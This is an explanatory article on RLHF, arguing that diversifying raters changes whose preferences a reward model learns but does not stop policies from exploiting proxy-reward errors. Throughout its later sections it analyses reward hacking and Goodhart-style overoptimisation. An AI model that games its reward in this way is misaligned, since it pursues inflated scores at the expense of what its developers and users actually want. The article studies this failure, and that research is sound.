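# Why diversifying annotators does not by itself address proxy-reward overoptimisation

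## Learning a reward from human comparisons and optimising against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second model learns from their choices to score any response, and the developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. A common suggestion for improving the method is to recruit a wider range of people to do the comparing. This affects whose preferences the score reflects, but it does not ensure that the score stays accurate once the language model is trained to raise it.

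The second model is the reward model. A rater is a person who compares or scores responses, and a reward model's rater pool is the group of raters whose judgements train it.

Developers ask for human comparisons because qualities such as tone or tact have no single correct answer that a model could copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two newer methods alongside RLHF: automatic checks, mostly in mathematics and code, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model acting as judge applies to each response. *PaperGym* (2026) describes automatic checks as the dominant method for training reasoning, but they need tasks with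 a clear right answer. *RubricHub* (2026) gives this limit as the reason for extending rubrics to open-ended work. *PaperGym* also warns that training can exploit the blind spots of an AI judge, so the accuracy of the reward is a concern even when no human rater took part.

### The pipeline

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word of a text. The team first trained it to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of them written by the raters. The resulting model could follow instructions passably and was the starting point for the four steps that follow.

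1. **Sample responses.** The model writes several responses to one prompt. In InstructGPT the number was between four and nine.
2. **Collect comparisons.** A rater ranks the responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so one sitting produces many comparisons. The team gathered rankings on about 33,000 prompts.
3. **Fit a reward model.** The developer takes a language model, removes the final layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next word, and substitutes a layer that produces a single number. Training then adjusts this model until its numbers predict the raters' choices.
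4. **Optimise the language model.** The language model (in this role the usual term is the policy) writes responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all.

In the fourth step, the reward model replaces the raters entirely. If it gives a bad response a high score, no rater corrects the score, and the algorithm makes that response more common.

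Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting fresh comparisons of the trained model's responses and fitting a new reward model to them. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Their reward model therefore learned mainly from those models' responses, then had to score a policy whose responses became less like them as training continued.

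### The Bradley–Terry model

Step three needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It takes the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B to depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. With equal rewards the prediction is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is about 95%.

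The raters' choices are known but the rewards are not, so training uses the formula to infer the rewards from the choices. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset, which raises the scores of often-chosen responses relative to the ones they were chosen over.

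The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 give the same predictions as rewards of 102 and 101. Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can determine only relative rewards. We therefore cannot tell from a reward of 5 alone whether an answer is good. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this by shifting their scores so that the example answers averaged zero.

The formula also assigns one reward to each response, regardless of who made the comparison. A 73–27 split in favour of A produces a reward difference of about 1 whether each rater wavers between the two responses or 73% of raters firmly want A and the rest firmly want B. This is where pooling conflicting preferences from a varied group of raters begins to cause problems.

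### Optimising with a KL penalty

The simplest aim for step four would be to make the average reward as high as possible. Liu and colleagues explain why developers avoid it: when the reward model is imperfect, the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward instead of improving. The usual objective therefore subtracts a charge for drifting:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

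Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy in training and π_ref the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from π. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical. If the starting model splits evenly between two possible responses and training shifts the split to 90–10, the divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

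The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from its starting point, so a higher β keeps it closer. The KL budget is how far a developer lets the policy move, whether by choosing β or by stopping training at a certain point. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word). They said this was to limit overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising after the true objective has levelled off or begun to fall. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that keeps each update small.

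The objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring response ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. The multiplier is the same whether the extra point of reward reflects a better answer or a mistake in the reward model, because the penalty applies to every departure from the starting model and contains no information about where the mistakes are.

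Real training only approximates this solution, since no algorithm can visit every possible response. But the direction of the pressure is the same.

### Best-of-n sampling

There is a way to optimise against a reward model without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger selection. The method is cheap to set up, and it is popular in experiments because a simple expression describes how far it moves from the starting model:

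KL ≈ log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The divergence grows slowly with n, so raising it much further this way takes very many samples.

Let u be the fraction of the starting model's possible responses that have a lower reward than a given response. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its probability density is n · u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density for the winning response, log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u). The average of log u for the winning response is −1/n, and substituting this gives the expression above.

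Many papers have stated this formula as an exact equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far smaller. Its counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. At most, best-of-n chooses the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation of the equality fails here because it assumes that the draws are all different.

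The expression is a good approximation for long responses, because a model writing several paragraphs will almost never produce the same text twice, but it can be very inaccurate for one-word answers. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single response has a probability above δ, the expression overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a billion and n at 1,000, that bound is 0.002.

The expression depends only on n, not on the reward model. At a given n, a reward model trained on comparisons from forty contractors and one trained on comparisons from a representative sample of a whole country move the output about equally far from the starting model, though they may select quite different responses. Replacing the raters therefore does not reduce the selection pressure on the reward model.

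### Who the raters are and how often they agree

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers. They followed instructions written by the researchers, whom they could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. To save money, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each. The team wrote that the procedure aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

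It is harder to say who rates for current systems. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five developers. Most explained how they collected comparisons, but gave little detail about how they chose and trained raters or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data. He also found that developers increasingly rely on model-generated data, including feedback from models in place of people. People are still involved, however. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that workers from data-work platforms help improve the company's models through "preference selection", and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) includes preference data for reinforcement learning in its description of the training text.

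Raters agree with each other on roughly three comparisons in four. Guessing would give 50%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. The team hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test and kept its labels out of the training data. That group agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier study that used the same method on summaries, reports 72% agreement among its raters. In that study, agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the most difficult pairs, to about 85%.

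If every rater independently picked the more popular response with the same probability p, two raters would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 73% agreement would mean that each rater picked the more popular response about 84% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent. In the summary study, taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Pairs of researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons when working separately, and on about 95% of the ones they discussed. Discussion may have corrected slips, or one researcher may have persuaded the other, so the 95% does not prove that they wanted the same thing from the start. Agreement rates also cannot reveal mistakes that raters share, because two people who both believe a confidently stated falsehood count as agreeing.

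Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the particular raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and had the models predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for raters whose comparisons were in the training data. Raters agreed with one another at about the latter rate, so the reward model predicted a rater's choice roughly as well as another rater's choice would have. The small drop for the fifth group suggests that the models had learned more than individual raters' habits. But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so this is a weak test of how well the models would predict the choices of a really different pool. It is an even weaker test of the reward under optimisation, because the raters had mostly compared ordinary outputs from models early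 in training. A reward model can predict those choices well and still give badly wrong scores to the rare responses that a long search turns up.

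## Bias about whose preferences are learned

A developer has to state a target before anyone can call a rater pool biased. The target consists of a population, such as everyone who will use the system, and a rule for combining that population's considered preferences into one ranking. The rule could be majority vote or average utility, where a person's utility for a response is a number for how much they value it. Representation bias is the gap between the preferences of the rater pool and those of the target population. For example, InstructGPT's contractors would be an ideal pool if they were themselves the target population, but they were probably a poor one for a model meant for the whole world.

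*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a secular reply (A) and others a reply that affirms their faith (B). Suppose a quarter of the target population is secular and chooses A 80% of the time, while the rest is religious and chooses A 30% of the time. The population as a whole chooses A in 42.5% of comparisons, so B is the more popular reply.

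If 90% of the raters come from the secular group, the pool chooses A in 75% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward 1.10 higher than B's. A representative pool would put B ahead by 0.30. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the narrow pool would only estimate the wrong figure more precisely. Optimisation then enlarges the difference. If the policy starts out equally likely to produce A and B, and the KL coefficient β is 0.1, training on the narrow pool's reward makes A about 59,000 times as likely as B, while training on the representative pool's reward makes B about 20 times as likely as A. The narrow pool's reward model matches its raters' preferences exactly, so training has not exploited any mistake in it.

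### How much preferences differ between populations

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) tested whether different people favour different models. The team recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, and asked each to hold six conversations with language models, two on any topic, two touching on the participant's values and two on something controversial. Up to four models from a set of 21 answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The team collected 8,011 conversations in late 2023.

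The ranking of the models depended on who did the rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 participants were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly. Some may also come from people in different places asking about different things. But Kirk and colleagues found that people still disagreed about the answers to nearly identical prompts, such as 14 versions of "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

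Zhang and colleagues controlled the prompts and responses more tightly. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four responses to each. One response was the default answer of the language model Llama 3.3. The researchers chose the other three to vary along a known dimension of human values. Most sets of responses used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the second from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

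Participants within each country varied widely on both dimensions, but the five countries' distributions were similar. The researchers suggest that everyday requests, such as travel tips or help with a wedding toast, do not reveal national differences the way survey questions about God or abortion do. The countries did differ in how often people chose the default Llama answer, from 61% of the time in the United States to 35% in India. Because the distributions were similar, recruiting raters from more countries may add less variety than a developer expects on some questions, and a pool from one country can already contain most of the disagreement.

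### How one reward combines conflicting preferences

Even if a developer recruits a perfectly representative pool of raters, the reward model still has to turn their conflicting choices into one score per response. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the rule the model applies when the data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as who the rater is.

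The rule is the Borda count, which is also a voting method. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning a comparison, taken over all the responses it could face. The theorem states that the fitted reward ranks response a above response b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The reason lies in how the Bradley–Terry loss behaves. It reaches its minimum when, for every response a, the average win rate that the model predicts equals the actual one:

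average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Borda count of a

The left side increases with r(a), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real training meets these conditions only approximately, so its rewards will roughly follow the Borda count.

With only two responses, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, which ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The chatbot can mention or omit the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students are well off, find the information a slight nuisance, and lose 1 unit of utility each. The other 20% gain 20 units each, because the information may determine whether they can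 afford college. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But even if the annotator pool matches this population exactly, when everyone picks the answer they prefer, 80% of comparisons favour omitting the grant, and that answer gets a reward about 1.39 higher.

With three or more responses, the reward can even go against the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. B loses to A but beats C every time, which gives it the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, when 60% actually choose A. If raters had never seen C, A would have had the higher reward. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses were in the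 comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the reward still ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every response. The grant example fails this condition because low-income students depart from the average by far more on one response than on others. The paper also proves that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a choice between two responses shows which one a person prefers but not by how much.

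Whether the Borda count is a fault depends on the developer's target. It gives less weight to extreme preferences, which harms the low-income students, but according to the paper, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. A representative pool gives the developer what they wanted if the stated rule is the Borda count, but if the stated rule is average utility, the ranking can be wrong even when the pool is perfectly representative.

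### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, quantified how bad this can get. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half of what was possible. All their main bounds apply even when the developer has unlimited comparisons from the target population, so a better choice of raters cannot remove them.

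Their model gives each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. Users choose according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

P(user picks x over y) = σ(s · (u(x) − u(y)))

The parameter s measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. The paper writes it as β, but it is not the KL coefficient. If someone comparing a response they value at 1 with one they value at 0 chooses the lower-valued response 1% of the time, s is log 99, or about 4.6. If the error rate is 0.01%, s is about 9.2.

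When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly s/2 (2.34 for s = 4.6). For example, suppose 2.3% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.7% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The first group picks A 99% of the time. The second group barely prefers the alternatives, so its choices are almost random and lean only slightly against A. These effects cancel, and every pair of responses splits 50–50. No method can therefore tell from the comparisons that A has an average utility of 0.023 and the others about 0.0098.

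RLHF does worse than this limit. With no restriction on how far the policy can move, its worst-case distortion at s = 4.6 is above 2.34 and at most 5.5. This distortion grows at least in proportion to s and at most in proportion to s².

A KL budget makes the worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with s, using an example with three responses. With s = 4.6, it works as follows:

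- 96% of users value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0. The other 4% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. The average utility of A is therefore 0.21 and that of B is 0.04.
- Nearly all the comparisons that involve A or B are against C. A beats C 4.6% of the time. B beats C 4.9% of the time, almost entirely thanks to the 4% who love it. B therefore gets a higher reward than A.
- The starting model writes A and B about equally often and almost never writes C. A KL budget of log 2 is enough to move all of the probability from A to B, but nowhere near enough to make C common.

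The policy moves to B, and users get about a fifth of the utility that A would have given them. Without the KL limit, the mistake would be harmless because C has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. At s = 9.2, the same construction needs a minority of only 0.04%, and the loss rises to a factor of about 270.

This worst case depends on raters mostly judging a kind of response that the starting model hardly ever writes. When the compared responses come from the starting model itself, Gölz and colleagues have shown only that the loss can be at least proportional to s, and they leave open how large it can get. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models' responses have more reason to worry than those who sample responses from their own starting model.

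The paper also analyses Nash learning from human feedback, which uses predicted win rates instead of a single reward. This method looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the KL budget. Its distortion is at most 2.34 at s = 4.6, with or without a KL budget. The exponential loss therefore comes from fitting one reward to everybody, and Nash learning avoids it without changing the raters.

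### Preferences that the comparisons cannot reveal

Raters can only choose among the responses they see. If every reply to the bereaved user is secular, a religious rater will pick the one with the best advice or the kindest tone, and the choice will not show whether they would have preferred a religious reply. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on r(A) − r(B). If the reward includes a term w × (religious content) and both responses have equal religious content, the term cancels, so the comparison cannot help to estimate w.

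Zhang and colleagues found that this happens often. They had 21 language models answer the survey's everyday prompts in English, and a GPT-4o judge classified the values in the answers. Nearly all the models gave secular-rational, self-expressive answers. Their scores covered a region that contained only 41% of the human participants' scores. The true mismatch may be smaller, because the main analysis left out the many occasions when people chose the default Llama answer. Even so, the models' answers clearly lacked variety. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model, as developers often do for comparisons, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time.

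They then tested whether models could learn a preference from such responses. They kept PRISM's opening prompts but replaced the human ratings with choices by a GPT-4o judge that always favoured one value, for instance by choosing the more traditional response. They trained Llama models on these choices and measured how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's on that value. If training had no effect, the rate would be about 50%. The results below are for traditional values, using direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

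| Source of the compared responses | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled independently | 49% | 50% |
| 21 models (PRISM's own responses) | 56% | 53% |
| One model, asked for four answers with diverse values | 81% | 82% |

The judge represented an extreme change to the rater pool, since every "rater" wanted the same thing. With ordinary responses, the model still changed very little. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" worked far better than sampling from 21 models. The pattern mostly held for other values and training methods, though a few preferences were partly learned from ordinary responses, with win rates of up to 68%. The same judge made the choices and scored the results, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels only about 80% to 85% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how the candidate responses affect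 training, but it provides little evidence of how real raters would have chosen.

The team used the diverse-answers prompt to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, so researchers can see where raters disagree. The project also shows how hard it is to recruit a representative pool. The team gave its recruiting company target proportions for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the final pool differed considerably from those targets. Every rater also needed some English, even those who rated in Hindi or Portuguese.

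### What a broader pool achieves

Recruiting a broader pool reduces representation bias, and PRISM directly tests how much this can matter. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups from their UK and US samples, let each group choose its favourite of the 21 models by average rating, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Larger representative groups were less likely to pick a model that the wider population disliked. In the US sample, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than representative groups of 100, and people outside a selecting group generally fared worse when that group chose alone.

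Models chosen by groups of 100 white participants suited the US population as a whole slightly better than models chosen by representative groups, but suited non-white people less well. A developer who checked only the population average would have seen no reason to broaden the pool. Even the single model that best suited the US sample was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared, usually alongside three other models.

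The experiment involved choosing among finished models, without a reward model or optimisation, so it isolates the benefit of asking the right people. That benefit carries over to more elaborate methods, such as learning a distribution of rewards, setting separate objectives for different groups or personalising the model to each user, because they all need comparisons from the people they are meant to serve.

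## Exploitation of errors in a learned reward

Even when the right people make the comparisons, the policy trains on a reward model's estimate of their preferences, and that estimate is always wrong about some responses. The proxy error on a response is the gap between the learned reward and the quantity it should estimate. A reward model can be right on average while it overrates some responses and underrates others. Optimisation favours the overrated ones because it selects for high scores, and overrated responses are more likely to have them.

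Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the exploitation of reward errors to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the winning bid usually comes from someone who estimated too high. In best-of-n sampling, the candidate responses are like the bids, and the more candidates there are, the more the winner's score tends to overstate its quality.

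### A worked example

Suppose a reward model scores each response V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the proxy error. Across responses, V and X are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41.

Suppose we draw 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 5.015 as the expected difference between the largest and smallest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. Because the distribution is symmetric about zero, the expected maximum is half of that, about 2.51. Multiplying by 1.41 gives an expected highest score of about 3.55.

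To find how much of this score is true value, we can use a standard result for normal variables:

average V among responses with score s = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The two variances are equal here, so the fraction is one half. The winner's expected true value and expected error are both about 1.77, even though the errors average zero over all the responses the model could write.

| Responses drawn (n) | Expected winning score | Expected true value of the winner | Expected true value if we could select on V itself |
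|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selecting on the flawed score achieves about 71% of what selecting on the true value would, for any n. If the error variance were 3 instead of 1, the figure would be 50%, and the response selected from 100 would have a true value of 1.25. Reducing the error therefore raises the true value of the selected response. One way is to average several reward models, though *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that such ensembles reduce but do not eliminate the exploitation of errors.

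The true value keeps rising down the table. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They point out that if this were the only effect, the true reward would always rise along with the learned one. Optimising harder would improve the model by less than the learned scores indicated, but would never make it worse. For the true value to fall, the errors must be of a different kind.

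### What makes the true value fall

Very large errors may be more common than a normal distribution allows. With normal errors, a score of 10 most likely comes from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, because two fairly extreme draws are much more probable than a single draw of 10. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose V is distributed as before, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 responses, and a true value above 10 about once in 10²³. Almost every very high score therefore comes from a very large error and is weak evidence of the response's quality. The average true value is about 1.4 among responses that score 4, about 0.4 among those that score 10, and about 0.04 among those that score 100.

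Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings the average true value back to where it started. A KL penalty does not rule this out. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps growing, as in the table.

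Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, and both appeared to be light-tailed. Starling's rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. An automated search for text that Starling would reward extremely highly reached only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and newer reward models could differ. Still, heavy tails are probably not the usual cause of the declines found in experiments.

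Kwa and colleagues suggest that the cause is dependence between error and true value. They give an example in which V is again standard normal. Responses with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all other responses have no error. The reward is then unbiased at every level of true value, and no tail is heavy. But a score of 10 requires either a true value ten standard deviations above average or a middling response with an error of about 9, which is only four and a half standard deviations. The middling response is far more likely. The average true value is about 0.9 among responses that score 1.7, and about 0.3 among those that score 4. (The paper says that it tends to 0 as the score grows. It actually tends to 1, because the best of the middling responses need slightly smaller errors, but it still never gets back above what a middling response can offer.)

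Something similar happens with real reward models on problems that have correct answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, where c stands for correct and w for wrong. If the correct responses have the higher mean but the wrong ones vary more, accuracy rises at first and then falls. The turning point is roughly at

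n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

With a gap of 1 between the mean scores and standard deviations of 1 for correct and 1.5 for wrong responses, n* is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong responses is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. The number of samples a developer can safely draw therefore depends heavily on how much the scores of wrong responses vary, which average accuracy does not measure.

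Yano and colleagues tested whether real reward models fit this description. They used six highly ranked reward models to score a dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and code. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more. In some settings, accuracy fell as n grew. An unrepresentative target cannot explain this fall, because whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct does not depend on anyone's culture or values.

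In open-ended writing, a reward model's errors tend to lie in the direction the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If the longer answer was always the better one among the responses raters compared, a reward model could learn that longer is better without limit, and no comparison would correct it. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, eventually reaching lengths at which extra text no longer helps. Gao and colleagues call a failure outside the range of the training data extremal Goodhart, and report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) provides some evidence that the policy's movement matters. Correcting the reward model as the policy changed produced a higher true score than keeping it fixed with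 the best KL coefficient.

### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters is expensive because people have to judge the policy's responses again at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the raters with a gold reward, a fixed scoring model that stands in for the true objective and also supplies the labels. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project.

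The policy generated pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model labelled the response it scored higher as the preferred one. The team kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train new reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results.

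The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell.

The choice of raters cannot explain the fall. One fixed model supplied every label and defined the target, so there was no representation bias or disagreement between raters. The model always chose the response it scored higher, so the labels contained no noise either. A developer who recruited a perfectly representative sample of humanity and resolved all of its disagreements would start from the same position as Gao and colleagues, who still got overoptimisation.

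Some of the error probably arose because the proxies were all smaller than the gold model and so may not have been able to copy it exactly. But human judgement seems unlikely to be easier to copy than a 6-billion-parameter network.

### The shape of the curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score. They measure how far the policy has moved as d = √KL, the square root of its divergence from the starting model, and set the gold score of the starting model to zero. The formula for best-of-n sampling is

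R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score improves early on, and β how strongly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues fitted both as positive numbers, separately for each method and proxy. They link the gap between α and the proxy's own higher slope to regressional Goodhart, and attribute most of the β term, and so the fall in the gold score, to extremal Goodhart. This is an interpretation of the curves that the experiment did not test directly.

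For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd. It is zero at d = α/(2β), where R peaks at α²/(4β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the gold score would peak at d = 2 with a gain of 1. The KL there would be 4, which corresponds to about 150 samples per prompt. At d = 4 the gain would be gone, and beyond that the selected responses would be worse than the starting model's. Because KL is the square of d, the gain disappears at four times the KL of the peak.

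For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd, and falls back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. The decline is gentler than in best-of-n, but the two should not be compared at equal KL because reinforcement learning uses much more KL to reach the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure of optimisation across different methods.

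The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the rest of the curve when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula, however, cannot be right for very small movements, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With policies of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 training comparisons, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with reward model size, so a larger reward model made the peak later and higher but did not remove it.

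More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but their effects on α and β were less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which would give a test loss of 0.693. New comparisons helped much more than repeated training on old ones. The test loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

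Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely changed the KL at which the gold score peaked, although a policy of 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one of 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. They also found that adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

### How slowly more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

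√( min(log M, K) )

The rule comes from a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. There are two separate ceilings on the gain:

- **The KL budget.** When rewards are normally distributed, no policy within a divergence of K from the starting model can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). This holds even if the developer knows every reward exactly.
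- **The comparisons.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so the best possible strategy is to pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

The lower of the two ceilings applies, and Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a reward model that come within a constant factor of it. If K is much smaller than log(pM), the developer does not use all the information in the comparisons. If K is much larger, the comparisons cannot reliably guide the extra movement. The model shows that gains stop there but does not predict how steeply the true reward will fall.

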